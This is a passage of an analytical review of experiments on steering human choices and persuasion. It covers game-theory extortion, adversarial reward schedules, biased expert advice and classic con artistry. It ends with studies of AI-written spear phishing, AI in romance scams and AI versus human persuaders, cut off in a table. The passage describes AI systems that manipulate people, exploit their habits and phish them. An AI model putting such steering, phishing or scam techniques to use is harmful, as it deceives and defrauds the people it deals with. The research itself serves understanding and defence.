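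Those 13 earned 27.1 cents per interaction and their partners 16.1. In the other 16 groups with replacement, both sides averaged 22.1 cents. Some of that difference may reflect the kind of person who chooses to extort. But the power to replace partners was assigned at random, so greater intelligence cannot explain why extortion was so much more common among the players who had that power. The few partners who resisted were soon replaced, and the questionnaires suggest that many of the replaced students came to regret how they had played early on.

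Extortion can even depend on the target knowing about it. *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff* (D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo, 2021) reports an experiment with a related game in which only one of the two roles can earn more than the reward for mutual cooperation. Players met a new partner every round. Of the players in the advantaged role, 10 of 29 earned more than that reward when partners could see how often they had cooperated in the past, but none of 27 did when partners could see only their last move. A visible record lets a player establish that he cooperates, say, three times in four, and each partner must then accept that rate or forgo cooperation. The partners are in much the same position as the admitting officer in Rudinow's story, who knew Smith's whole plan and still had to let him in.

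### Steering choices with a limited supply of rewards

An extorter doesn't need to understand its opponent, so these games reveal little about how much understanding helps. *From choice architecture to choice engineering* (Dan and Loewenstein, 2019) announced a competition that is a better test. Participants choose between two options 100 times and learn after each choice whether it earned them a cent. The entrants decide when each option will pay, and try to make participants choose one option, the target option, as often as possible.

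The organisers required exactly 25 rewards on each option, because otherwise an entrant could easily succeed by always rewarding the target option and never the other. About 6 × 10<sup>46</sup> fixed schedules satisfy that rule. Entrants could submit one of these or a program that reacted to each participant's choices.

Dan and Loewenstein first tried the task on a simulated learner that used Q-learning, a standard method that keeps a running estimate of what each option pays and usually picks the better one. A simple schedule put all the target option's rewards at the beginning and all the other option's at the end. It led the learner to choose the target 55% of the time, where 50% would mean no preference. A fixed schedule optimised for Q-learning raised this to 64%, and a program that reacted to each choice reached 70%. But a fixed schedule optimised for a different model of learning reached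 only 53%, slightly less than the simple schedule.

The competition then tested the entries on more than 3,000 people. According to Technion UK (2025), the most effective schedule came from a psychological model called CATIE, which combines several tendencies, including following trends and sticking with the previous choice. That schedule did significantly better than those based on Q-learning or on intuition alone. This ranking presumably covers only fixed schedules, because a program that reacted to participants did even better.

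*Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns* (Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem, 2025) describes that program, which was based on the idea that people like regular patterns. At first, every second choice of the target option earned a reward. The interval then grew in stages to every fifth choice, and later shortened again. If a participant tried the other option, the pattern stopped until they had gone back to choosing the target for a while. The program placed many of the other option's rewards on trials when the participant was likely to choose the target anyway, so few people found them, and it left the rest for the end.

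The 262 people who faced two nearly identical versions of this program chose the target option 69.8% of the time on average, about five percentage points more than under the best fixed schedule. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues based the program on a plausible idea about what attracts people, without a mathematical model of how they learn. The result doesn't show that such ideas work better than models, because their program could react to each person and the CATIE schedule could not.

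The participants lost little by following the pattern. Those who divided their choices fairly evenly won 28 rewards on average and the rest won 24.6, a difference of about three cents. With more money at stake, people might have explored the other option more. They chose it three times in ten despite being steered away from it.

### An adversary trained on a model of people

Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, automated the search for ways to steer people's choices. They began with records of people doing a task when nobody was trying to influence them, and trained a small neural network to predict each person's next choice from what that person had already done and seen. A second network, the adversary, then practised on this model, because practising on real people would have taken far too long. It received a reward whenever the simulated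 person did what the researchers wanted. The researchers then tested the trained adversary on new volunteers in three tasks.

| Task | What the adversary controlled | Result with new volunteers |
|---|---|---|
| Choose between two options 100 times | When each option would pay, with 25 rewards for each | 157 people chose the target option 70% of the time |
| Press a key for a common shape and hold back for a rare one, over 350 trials | The order of the shapes, with the rare one in 10% of trials | 139 people averaged 11.7 errors, compared with 9.5 when the order was random |
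| Invest money with a partner over ten rounds | How much of each investment to repay | An adversary trained to earn as much as possible earned significantly more than one trained to be fair, in tests on 364 people |

The first task was the one from the competition. In simulations, the adversary gave the target option several rewards early on. Once the simulated person had settled on it, the adversary assigned rewards to the other option, where they would go unnoticed. It also learned to exploit individual habits. If someone tended to try the other option once and then go straight back, the adversary put a reward on that option just after they had left it.

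In the second task, the adversary could not see how a particular volunteer was responding. It placed more of the rare shapes towards the end, when people tended to make more mistakes, but spaced them out enough to avoid making people alert. Volunteers made about two extra errors in 350 trials as a result. Dezfouli and colleagues call any significant change an achievement in such a simple task, and the adversary did have little to work with.

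In the third task, the volunteer received 20 units each round and could invest any part of them. The researchers tripled the investment and gave it to the adversary, which decided how much to return. An adversary trained to earn as much as possible repaid generously at first, cut the repayments sharply once people trusted it, and returned nothing in the last round. A version trained to be fair also made large early repayments but went on to share the gains, leaving a smaller gap between the two players' earnings than random repayments did.

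### What a model of the target adds

Dezfouli and colleagues also trained an adversary on the choice task using Q-learning instead of data from people. Against their model of human choice, this adversary produced a bias of 58.1%, compared with 76.4% for the adversary trained on that model. Both could hand out the same 25 rewards on each option, so about two thirds of the bias above 50% depended on having the right model of the target. The adversary trained on the model of human choice was somewhat less effective against real people, producing a bias of 70%.

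The adversary applied all of this knowledge through things the researchers let it control. Without that control, it would have been like the prisoner who can predict the guard's every answer. Even a steerer who knows almost nothing about the target can, if it controls the payoffs, reward one option every time or follow the four probabilities in the extorter's table. Dezfouli and colleagues limited their adversary's budget because the problem would otherwise have been trivial. Such limits make a model of the target useful, since a steerer with few rewards has to place them well.

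A much more intelligent steerer might influence people's choices more with the same 25 rewards. The networks that modelled people in these experiments had no more than ten units in their memory layer, and current AI systems could probably predict people better. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues regard their 69.8% as a lower bound, because they chose several details of their program arbitrarily. However, their hand-written rule, which relied on one idea about how people behave, did about as well as the adversary trained with a detailed model of people's choices, as far as different groups of volunteers can be compared.

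## How far an expert's knowledge moves a novice

The steerers in those games controlled the reward for each choice. Many advisers have no such control and can only tell people things they don't know. Their advantage is in knowledge, which is different from intelligence. A mechanic who has looked at a car's brakes can tell the customer that they need replacing, but he may be no better than the customer at learning, predicting or planning.

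Expert advice is still a useful test, because greater intelligence would help a persuader largely by giving them knowledge that the target lacks. Economists can also model an adviser who knows the truth exactly, and learning more would not remove any limit on that adviser's influence. But the test leaves out other advantages of a superior mind, such as a better sense of which argument will work on a particular person. Real experts also tend to have some leverage, as a mechanic does when the customer's car is already on the ramp.

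### Advice from someone who wants something else

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) sets out the standard model of biased advice. A sender learns the state of the world and sends a message to an uninformed receiver, who then takes an action that affects them both. Game theorists call such advice cheap talk, because the sender gives up nothing by offering it and it binds nobody.

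Suppose that a minister has to set the budget for a flood barrier. The right figure could be anything from nothing to £100 million, with every amount equally likely. Her adviser knows the right figure but would like her to spend £5 million more than that, perhaps because his department will build the barrier. She knows about this bias. On a scale where £100 million is 1, let *s* be the right figure, *a* the amount she spends and *b* the adviser's bias, which here is 1/20. The usual version of the model gives them these payoffs:

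minister's payoff = −(*a* − *s*)²

adviser's payoff = −(*a* − *s* − *b*)²

The adviser wants a budget £5 million larger than the minister does, so he cannot credibly name an exact figure. If she believed him, he would add £5 million to the right figure. She would expect this and subtract £5 million, so he would add £10 million, and so on until the number meant nothing. Vague advice can be credible because exaggerating it is risky. If calling for a "large" budget would make her spend far more than even he wants, he will admit that the right budget is medium.

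Sobel and Crawford looked for equilibria, in which neither side would gain by changing how it sends or reads messages. In every equilibrium, the sender in effect divides the scale into intervals and reports only which one contains the truth. The minister then spends the midpoint of that interval. If the right figure falls exactly on a boundary, the adviser must find the two neighbouring midpoints equally attractive. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4*, a set of lecture slides from MIT, turns this condition into an equation for the boundaries *t*:

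*t*<sub>n+1</sub> = 2*t*<sub>n</sub> − *t*<sub>n−1</sub> + 4*b*

Each interval is 4*b* longer than the one below it. When *b* is 1/20, the difference is 0.2, so three intervals have lengths *x*, *x* + 0.2 and *x* + 0.4. These must add up to 1, so *x* is 2/15 and the boundaries are at 2/15 and 7/15.

| Right figure | Adviser's message | Minister spends |
|---|---|---|
| £0 to £13.3 million | "Small" | £6.7 million |
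| £13.3 million to £46.7 million | "Medium" | £30 million |
| £46.7 million to £100 million | "Large" | £73.3 million |

A fourth message is impossible, because four intervals would need 4*x* + 1.2 = 1, and no interval can have a negative length. A larger bias allows fewer messages. Two intervals need 2*x* + 4*b* = 1, which is possible only if *b* is below 1/4. If the adviser wants £25 million or more above the right figure, the minister should ignore everything he says about it. Better information cannot help the adviser, because he already knows the figure exactly.

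Even with three messages, the adviser cannot raise average spending. Across all possible cases, the minister spends an average of £50 million, the same as she would without advice. His knowledge makes her budgets more accurate, which they both like, but she allows for his bias every time. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, a survey of experiments on the subject, Blume, Lai and Lim (2017) mention that economists have used the model to explain why credit ratings are so coarse.

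These limits depend on the receiver knowing the adviser's bias and reasoning correctly about it. An adviser much more intelligent than the minister might hide what he wants, and then she would not know how much to discount his advice. He might also find a subject on which he has no reason to mislead her. Wolitzky describes a seller with two products who wants to sell one of them and does not care which. The customer learns nothing from being told to buy something, but the seller can honestly say which product is better. In the example, this raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3, and the customer benefits too.

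### Choosing which evidence exists

A sender can do better by choosing what evidence to gather. In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) imagine a prosecutor who wants a conviction in every case and a judge who wants only correct verdicts. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The judge convicts if guilt seems at least as likely as innocence, so without evidence she acquits everyone. The prosecutor chooses how to investigate, including which forensic tests to run and whom to subpoena, but the law requires him to report the full outcome.

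With a perfect investigation, the judge would convict 30 defendants in every hundred. The prosecutor gets more convictions with a flawed investigation that incriminates all 30 guilty defendants and 30 of the 70 innocent ones, and clears the other 40. The judge knows that half of the 60 incriminating reports are wrong. She needs only an even chance of guilt to convict, so she convicts all 60, even though she knows that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions.

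The judge makes no mistake in her reasoning. Her beliefs must average out to the true rate of guilt, and they do, since she puts the probability of guilt at 50% in 60 cases and at 0% in the other 40, which averages 30%. The prosecutor can only choose how to spread that average across the cases, so his highest possible conviction rate is the share of defendants who are guilty divided by the probability of guilt that the judge demands, or 0.3/0.5 = 60%. If she demanded 90%, his best rate would be one third, however clever he was. The investigation does not make the judge more accurate. She reaches the right verdict in 70 cases out of 100, as many as if she had acquitted everyone.

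All this assumes that the prosecutor has commitment power. He must fix the investigation before he knows the result, the judge must know what he chose, and he must not distort what it finds. If he could announce "guilty" whatever the investigation found, he would say it every time and she would never convict. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that he can withhold results without changing the outcome, as long as the judge can verify what he discloses and knows which investigation he ran. Outside institutions often provide this commitment. American prosecutors must disclose material evidence that favours the accused, and major medical journals consider only clinical trials that researchers registered before enrolling anyone.

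Kamenica and Gentzkow also prove that no other way of communicating would give the sender a larger gain. This sets a limit on persuasion, at least when the receiver updates her beliefs correctly and the sender cannot pay or threaten her. The prosecutor can reach that limit only by controlling what the judge can find out, which is a form of leverage and more than just talk.

In the laboratory, people roughly follow this logic. Frechette (2017) presented an experiment in which senders chose a public rule for reporting the colour of a ball to receivers and could then secretly revise it, with a known chance that the original rule would apply anyway. Senders learned to exploit commitment and receivers reacted to it, though neither did so by quite the amount theory predicts.

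### How people respond to biased advice

Real receivers are more trusting than the minister in the model. Cai and Wang (2003), in *Overcommunication and Bounded Rationality in Strategic Information Transmission Games*, tested cheap talk on students at the University of California, Los Angeles. A computer drew 1, 3, 5, 7 or 9 and showed the number only to the sender, who sent the receiver a message about it. The receiver chose a number from 1 to 9 and earned most by matching the number drawn. The sender earned most if the receiver's choice was too high by a fixed amount that both players knew.

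When that amount was 4, the theory predicts that the receiver will ignore the message and choose 5. The correlation between messages and choices should then be zero, but over 580 rounds it was 0.542. Receivers had some reason to listen, because senders were also more honest than predicted, with a correlation of 0.391 between the true number and the message. But receivers trusted the messages too much. When a sender said 5, the true number averaged 3.25, and 44% of the time it was 1. Receivers earned 65.84 points a round but would have averaged 71.59 by choosing 5 every time. Senders earned 36.89 points instead of the predicted 29.46.

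The computer assigned the roles at random in each round, so the senders were no more intelligent than the receivers. Most receivers must also have played the sender and felt the temptation to exaggerate. Cai and Wang found no clear learning effect over 31 rounds, even though both players saw the true number after each one. But nobody met the same partner twice, so receivers could not work out who was lying to them.

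Hsieh and Wang (2016), in *Cheap Talk Games*, found similar behaviour among Taiwanese participants. *Numeric vs natural language messages in experimental cheap talk games* found that people remain too trusting when senders can write whatever they like instead of picking a number. Free text benefited senders more than receivers, but it also made outcomes more efficient.

A biased sender can therefore gain from talk even when theory predicts no gain. In Cai and Wang's experiment, however, the gain was only about seven points, compared with the 110 points a sender earned whenever the receiver did exactly what the sender wanted.

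### Estate agents and taxi drivers

Outside the laboratory, experts usually do work for people as well as advise them. An estate agent, for example, knows the local market better than most clients and earns a share of the sale price. If the agent personally keeps 1.5%, waiting for an offer $10,000 higher earns the agent only $150, possibly for several more weeks of work, while the client gets most of the rest. The agent therefore has a good reason to recommend accepting an early offer.

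Levitt and Syverson (2008), in *Market Distortions When Agents Are Better Informed*, compared homes that real estate agents sold for clients with homes the agents sold for themselves, where they keep the whole gain from waiting. After they adjusted for recorded differences between the houses, they found that the agents' own homes sold for 3.7% more (about $11,000 on a $300,000 house) and stayed on the market 9.5 days longer.

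The study was observational, so some of the gap may have other causes. Agents might, for example, keep their own houses in better condition or be under less pressure to move. Even if bad advice explains the whole gap, the agents moved the price only within a fairly narrow range. Their clients already wanted to sell and could not easily tell a good offer from a slightly low one, but they would probably have dropped an agent who recommended accepting half the going rate.

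*Don't get taken for a ride* (Balafoutas et al., 2013) describes an experiment in which five undercover passengers took 348 taxi rides on 16 routes in Athens, playing one of three roles. The "local" only named the destination in Greek. The "non-local Greek" added that he did not know the city, and the "foreigner" said the same in English. Greece has one set of taxi fares for the whole country, so drivers could assume that any Greek had some idea of the rules.

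Drivers hardly ever took locals on detours. The other two groups got detours about twice as long on average. About one foreigner in five paid more than the correct fare for the distance, compared with about 5% of the other passengers. Most drivers were honest with everybody, and Balafoutas, Beck and colleagues (2013), in *What Drives Taxi Drivers?*, found that drivers did not seem to single out passengers who looked rich.

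An earlier draft by Balafoutas, Beck and colleagues (2011), based on 174 rides, gives more detail about how the cheating worked. Passengers in groups of three took separate taxis from the same stand, a minute or two apart, each carrying a hidden GPS device that recorded the route. Fares averaged 4% above the cheapest ride in each group for locals, 9% for non-local Greeks and 19% for foreigners. Drivers overcharged on 19 rides, adding bogus surcharges on twelve, using the night tariff in daytime on six and leaving the meter off on one. The average overcharge was €4.30, about a third of a typical fare.

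The drivers knew the streets and the tariff equally well with every passenger. Only the passenger's apparent ability to check them varied, and each group of passengers lost money mainly on what it could not check. Detours were much more common than false charges, probably because a driver can always say he was avoiding traffic.

How much a passenger cares about the fare also matters. Quartz's *Don't ask for a receipt* describes a later experiment with 400 rides in Athens, in which every passenger claimed not to know the city. Half of them also asked for a receipt and said their employer would pay. Drivers were 17% more likely to overcharge these passengers, whose fares were 7% higher. They knew as little about Athens as the others, but the driver could expect them to care less about the bill.

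### Surgery and long-term medication

Doctors know far more about medicine than their patients, and their influence varies greatly with what the patient has to do. A Swiss study that Balafoutas and colleagues cite found that ordinary people were a third more likely than doctors and their families to have one of seven major operations. Doctors and their relatives may differ from other patients in health or in attitudes to risk, and some of the extra operations may reflect caution rather than greed. But the pattern fits the taxi results, because surgeons seem to operate more on people who are less able to question them.

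Long-term medication is a harder test of whether an expert's advice changes what people do. Doctors who prescribe pills for high blood pressure and their patients mostly want the same thing, for the patient to stay well. In the cheap talk model, *b*, the gap between the sender's and receiver's interests, is then close to zero, and the receiver can believe everything the sender says. Yet in 2003 the World Health Organization estimated that adherence to long-term treatment, meaning how closely patients follow what they agreed with their doctor, averaged only about 50% in rich countries.

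Some of these patients don't believe the doctor, but many do and still don't take their medication because they forget, run out of money or dislike the side effects. The model ends when the receiver chooses an action, whereas a patient with high blood pressure has to choose again every morning, at home, whether to take the medication. A surgeon needs the patient's consent only once and then operates while the patient is unconscious.

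A more intelligent doctor might do better, for instance by finding a drug that the patient needs to take only once a month. This would make the task easier, much as the Brelands got better results from their animals by choosing better tricks. But it would not give the doctor more control over a patient who had decided to stop taking the drug.

### Which decisions an expert can steer

Experts have the most influence when people delegate a decision to them and cannot judge the result. Their influence is also greater when the decision is a one-off, because the person has no later chance to change course or drop the expert. A foreigner's taxi ride meets all these conditions. So does much of the work that people now hand to AI systems, especially since people often fail to detect false claims from AI.

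Even a rough check can limit this kind of influence. Balafoutas suggests that customers mention a doctor in the family, real or not, or ask the mechanic to put the old parts in the boot. A second expert can help more. Wolitzky shows that if two experts both know the truth, and the novice can respond to any disagreement in a way both would hate, neither gains by lying as long as the other is honest. The novice only has to notice that the two answers differ, which takes no understanding of the subject. This works less well if no such response is available, and it fails if the experts can agree on a lie.

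Experts have much less influence over things people must keep doing for themselves, even when the advice is good and people believe it. They also struggle when the target knows what they want and can ignore them without losing much. A request outside the expert's job gives the target another reason to be suspicious. In the 174 taxi rides that Balafoutas and colleagues tracked, the drivers chose the route and sometimes added made-up charges, but they always took the passenger to the address he had asked for.

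## How con artists steer their victims

Con artists ask for much more than the taxi drivers in Athens did. They get people they met only days or weeks earlier to empty their bank accounts, and sometimes to sell property or steal from an employer. That counts as steering, and the con artist usually starts with no power over the victim.

### The stages of a big con

The linguist David Maurer (1940) described in *The Big Con* how American confidence men worked in the early twentieth century. He was studying criminals' slang, and the con men explained their trade to him along with the words for it.

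One early scheme was the fight store, run by a gang whose members played a millionaire, his secretary, two boxers and a doctor. The secretary would complain to the victim that his employer was a miser who travelled with a private boxer and bet heavily on him. He claimed the boxer had secretly agreed to lose the next fight, so anyone who bet against him was sure to win. The secretary said he could not place the bet himself, but would split the winnings with someone who did. The victim met the millionaire, fetched his money from home and bet it. In the sixth round the millionaire's boxer hit his opponent over the heart. The opponent fell with blood spurting from his mouth, and the doctor pronounced him dead. Everyone, including the victim, then hurried out of town before the police could arrest them as accessories to manslaughter.

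In later, larger games, a fake betting club or broker's office, called the big store, replaced the fight. Maurer lists ten steps for these games, and the steps fit into the stages below. He does not list isolating the victim from advice as a step, but the victim was isolated anyway by the nature of the deal.

| Stage | What the gang did | What it mainly depended on |
|---|---|---|
| Selecting the victim | Looked for well-off strangers and investigated them | Meeting many people, and some skill in judging them |
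| Building trust | Befriended the victim and introduced him to a partner who seemed rich or well connected | Clever talk and good acting |
| An early win | Let the victim make a profit | The gang's money and the victim's greed |
| Isolation from advice | Told the victim that the deal was dishonest, which gave him a reason to keep it secret | The victim's own motives |
| The large payment | Sent the victim home for all the money he could raise, then took it in the big store | A staged environment |
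| Keeping the victim quiet | Got him out of the way and bribed officials | The victim's guilt and the gang's connections |

Clever talk mattered most while the gang was building trust. After that, the victim relied largely on what he could see. Around 1900 Buck Boatwright, who ran a fight store in Missouri, kept the bets in a small safe against the wall. The safe had a second door at the back, so an assistant in the next room could take the money out and give it to another accomplice to bet again. Even a victim who reasoned perfectly from what he saw would have concluded that a great deal of money was being bet. Unlike the prosecutor in Kamenica and Gentzkow's model, con men could make up the evidence.

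The most impressive step was sending the victim home for his money. He was then out of the gang's reach, among people who might have warned him, yet he came back. The Brelands' chickens, by contrast, stopped playing baseball properly as soon as the cage was removed. The victim returned because he expected a large profit, which the profit he had already made helped him believe in. He also couldn't easily ask his banker for advice, because the plan was to cheat a millionaire. Con men probably told more stories about victims who returned than about those who changed their minds, so their accounts may overstate how often this step worked.

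Con men and police officials agreed that roughly 90% of victims never complained to the police. A victim who complained virtually had to admit that he had meant to cheat somebody else, so his part in the scheme gave the gang leverage over him that it had not had at the start. The old saying Maurer repeats, that you can't cheat an honest man, may be roughly true of these games but is false of fraud in general. Many people who lose money to romance scams, for example, did nothing dishonest.

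Con artists put much of their ingenuity into inventing the games. In the years after the railway reached Cheyenne, Wyoming, in 1867, a card sharp called Ben Marks opened a shop and filled the window with attractive goods, all priced at a dollar, to draw people into rigged card games inside. Gamblers across the country copied him. One in Chicago found that he made more money selling the goods than running the games, and his shop grew into a large department store.

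### Why some scammers send implausible messages

Maurer's con men chose their victims in person, whereas email scammers can write to millions of strangers, and many of their messages are oddly unconvincing. The typical "Nigerian" email offers a share of a fortune stuck in West Africa. Cormac Herley (2012) reports in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* that 51% of the scam emails on one website named Nigeria as the source of the money, and another 34% named other West African countries. By then the country was so closely associated with fraud that Google suggested "Nigerian scam" to people who typed its name. Since the scammers invent their stories, they could presumably name a country that would arouse less suspicion.

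Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, explains this by looking at costs. Sending the emails costs almost nothing, but each reply leads to a long correspondence that may come to nothing. Let *d* be the share of people who would eventually pay, *G* the net gain from each of them, and *C* the cost of pursuing someone who never pays. The average profit from pursuing everybody is then:

profit per person = *dG* − (1 − *d*)*C*

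This is positive only if *d* is greater than *C*/(*G* + *C*). For example, if 1% of people would pay, the gain from each person who pays has to be more than 99 times the cost of a failure. The same rule applies to the people who answer an email, and the email's wording affects who answers.

Suppose a scammer writes to a million people, of whom 100 would eventually pay. He gains $2,000 from each person who pays and spends $20 worth of time on each who doesn't. He can send a plausible email or an absurd one.

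| | Plausible email | Absurd email |
|---|---|---|
| Replies from people who would pay | 80 | 40 |
| Replies from people who would never pay | 10,000 | 500 |
| Gain | $160,000 | $80,000 |
| Cost of fruitless correspondence | $200,000 | $10,000 |
| Profit | −$40,000 | $70,000 |

The scammer breaks even if one in every 101 people who reply pays him. One in 126 people who reply to the plausible email pays, compared with about one in 14 for the absurd email. The absurd email loses half of his potential victims, but it also puts off 95% of the people who would have replied and never paid. Sceptical people who reply waste more of his time if they see through the scheme only at the last moment.

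Herley infers this from his model and does not compare the profits of real emails. Scammers may not have worked any of it out, but may just copy messages that made money for others.

A scammer who was better at spotting victims would have less need of an absurd story. Herley gives the example of an attacker who, shown one person who would pay and one who wouldn't, can tell which is which 90% of the time. The attacker gains nine times as much from a success as he loses on a failure. If one person in ten would pay, he makes the most money by pursuing 82% of the people who would. If only one in a hundred would pay, he should pursue just 34% of them, because the rest are too hard to distinguish from people who wouldn't. Greater intelligence would presumably make him better at telling the two groups apart. But learning to recognise victims takes many examples, and these are scarcest in the scams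 where recognising them matters most. An AI that had already learned a lot about people from other sources might need fewer examples.

In the worked example, the scammer gets money from 40 people in a million, or one in 25,000. Those 40 selected themselves by replying to an email that almost everyone else ignored, so they are poor evidence of his power over people in general. He would almost certainly fail with a person somebody else had picked. The method can work for a thief, who can use anybody's money, and perhaps for an AI that needs only a few helpers, but it would not get a particular engineer to hand over a password.

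### AI-written phishing

Phishing emails try to get the reader to click a harmful link or give away a password, and spear phishing tailors them to the recipient. Three experiments have compared AI-written emails with ones that people wrote. *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (Heiding, Schneier and colleagues, 2023) tested emails by GPT-4 against emails that people wrote using the V-Triad, a set of guidelines for making a message seem credible and relevant. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024), the AI also searched the web for information about each target. Its participants, recruited around universities, had agreed to receive marketing emails. *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) ran a much larger test on the staff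 of a German university, using small AI models on the researchers' own hardware.

| Experiment | People | Clicked a generic email | Clicked a human expert's email | Clicked an AI-tailored email |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heiding and colleagues, 2023 | 112 | 19–28% | 69–79% | 30–44% |
| Heiding and colleagues, 2024 | 101 | 12% | 54% | 54% |
| Czybik and colleagues, 2026 | about 7,700 | about 4% | 24.2% | 10.0% |

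AI working alone did not beat a skilled human in any of these experiments. The 2024 experiment found a tie, but with only about 25 people in each group, it could easily have missed a difference of 20 percentage points. The human experts sent everyone in their group the same email, inviting them to join a research project, while the AI researched each person and wrote them a separate message. That research brought no more clicks than one well-chosen offer to people with similar interests. A single offer would probably do worse with a more varied group.

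The German experiment compares skill more clearly. A researcher with expertise in phishing spent seven minutes on each of 100 people, using the same kind of public information as the AI, and got more than twice its click rate. Having more information about a target did not help the AI, which got clicks from 12.7% of the people with the least public information and only 6.3% of those with the most. Czybik and colleagues found that the models used fewer specific details when they had more to choose from, but people with a large public profile may also be warier. A better model could well beat a researcher who has seven minutes per person, particularly now that AI out-persuades human experts in conversation, although Czybik and colleagues treat the human result as an upper limit for such models.

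In these experiments, AI mainly made spear phishing cheap. Heiding and colleagues needed about 34 minutes per target to do by hand what the AI did for about four cents. The German emails cost about three cents each. *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026) estimates that automation could make large campaigns up to 50 times as profitable.

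*Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (Heiding and Lermen, 2025) tested AI-written emails on 108 older volunteers in California. Each person received between one and three emails, 268 in all, and 12 people (11%) clicked a link. Nobody received a human-written email for comparison, so the experiment cannot show whether the AI was better than a human scammer. The volunteers also knew they were in a study about email, which may have made them more careful.

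A click is only a first step, rather like agreeing to meet the millionaire. None of these experiments tried to get anyone's money.

### AI in romance scams

Romance scams take weeks or months of conversation. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues interviewed 145 people who had worked in or with the criminal compounds in Southeast Asia that run many of these scams. Most were low-level workers, and traffickers had forced many of them into the job.

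The scams follow Maurer's stages closely. Workers message large numbers of strangers and soon drop those who seem poor or sceptical. They move the others to private messaging apps, where the platform on which they met can no longer monitor the conversation. After weeks of friendly chat, the victim starts putting money into a fake investment website, which shows large gains and often allows a small withdrawal at first. The website serves the same purpose as the big store, for which Maurer's con men needed premises and a cast of accomplices, but one worker had heard that a ready-made fake site cost little more than $200.

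Gressel and colleagues also ran a seven-day experiment in which 22 volunteers texted with two partners, one human and one AI, believing that both were people. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. About ten volunteers (46%) complied with the AI's request, and about four (18%) complied with the human's. The volunteers also trusted the AI significantly more.

This is the best evidence so far that AI can be better than people at part of a con, but the human partners were university staff with six hours of training, not con artists, and they chatted as part of their ordinary work. The human partner recommended a puzzle game and the AI recommended a productivity tool, so some of the gap may reflect which app people wanted. Ten of the 32 people who started the study dropped out. The rest had agreed to chat with each partner for at least 15 minutes a day, which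 a real scammer cannot require.

The volunteers' comments suggest that patience contributed a lot to the AI's success. They sent it most of their messages and described it as a good listener who took an interest in everything they told it. One called its company "almost addictive". People can be just as attentive, but few can keep it up all day with dozens of strangers.

The scam compounds have used AI mostly as an assistant. All 34 insiders interviewed about AI from late 2024 onwards mentioned daily use of ChatGPT. Workers used it to translate messages, improve their style and draft replies. This makes workers somewhat more skilled, since they can now write fluently in languages they don't speak. But none of the insiders reported an AI running the whole scam. They said forced labour was still cheaper than AI, though the gap narrows as AI prices fall. Bosses also had senior staff handle the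 final stage, getting large sums out of the victim, because it required improvisation and a mistake could waste weeks of work.

Cheaper conversation would also change whom scammers pursue. If AI cut the cost of a fruitless correspondence in the worked example from $20 to 20 cents, the plausible email would earn $158,000 and the absurd one $79,900. The scammer would no longer need to scare off sceptics, so he would do better to send a convincing email to as many people as he could. He would get twice as many victims, even if he were no more persuasive in conversation.

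### How intelligent con artists and their victims are

Maurer attributed con men's success partly to their "high intelligence", but also to good organisation, corrupt officials and victims' reluctance to go to court. Luc Sante, in his introduction to a later edition of Maurer's book, writes that the best con men could have reached the top of any profession. These are the impressions of writers who plainly enjoyed their subject, and they concern the elite of the trade.

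In modern scam compounds, the people who talk to victims may need to contribute little themselves. In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87% of the staff found victims and won their trust. They worked from scripts and playbooks, which Gressel and colleagues say reduced the need for individual social skill. Someone had to write a good script, just as someone had to find the extorter's four probabilities in the prisoner's dilemma, but a frightened recruit can then copy and paste it.

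There is no good reason to think that victims are generally stupid. Maurer's con men needed people with money, and Sante mentions dentists and wholesale grocers who had done well in a rising stock market. Sante suggests that such people often attributed their luck to their own shrewdness, which may have made another sure thing easier to believe. More than half of the people around universities who received a tailored email in the 2024 experiment clicked on it. Most of the volunteers who chatted with Gressel's AI had degrees. Some suspected at times that it was not human, but nearly all of those who did decided it was human. These experiments included too few people without higher education to show whether education protects people.

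Each kind of fraud also depends on a different weakness. The big con worked on people who were greedy and willing to cheat, the Nigerian email works on the extremely credulous, and romance scams work on the lonely. A phishing email may require only that the reader is busy and happens to be looking for a research job.

According to FBI figures that Heiding and Lermen cite, more than 147,000 Americans aged 60 and over reported losing nearly $4.9 billion to online fraud in 2024, an average of about $33,000 each. Cognitive decline probably accounts for some of this, but older people also tend to have more savings to lose, and the totals don't show how much each contributes. One of the volunteers who clicked in California, an 85-year-old retired physician, said that he had recently almost lost money in a real phishing scam and that his bank had stopped the payment.

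## AI persuaders in controlled experiments

Con artists combine talk with staged evidence, fake websites and the victim's own hopes, so it is hard to tell how much the talk contributes. Controlled experiments on persuasion remove nearly everything else. The persuader types messages to a stranger who can disagree without consequences, and it cannot offer money or make threats. The AI models in these experiments were not superintelligent, but they had far wider knowledge than the people they talked to and could write much faster. If greater ability gives influence through talk alone, these experiments should show some sign of it.

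### AI against debaters and canvassers

Between October 2025 and May 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues ran four experiments that compared AI with strong human persuaders (debaters and canvassers). The experiments produced 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, each participant rated a British policy position from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a persuader who argued for it, and then rated it again. Participants did not know whether the persuader was a person or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about a subject outside politics. The AI persuaders were leading commercial models of the time, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and had instructions to argue with facts and evidence.

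The researchers tried to give the human side a good chance. They ran a three-week tournament in which 1,154 people tried to change strangers' minds, and invited roughly the top tenth to compete against the AI. Every debater had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters also picked the ten policy positions, choosing ones they expected to argue well. The canvassers worked for a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers.

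| Human persuaders | Preparation | Pay | Their effect (pp) | AI's lead (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary people | None | £12 an hour, with £10 extra for the top tenth | 4.7 | 8.2 |
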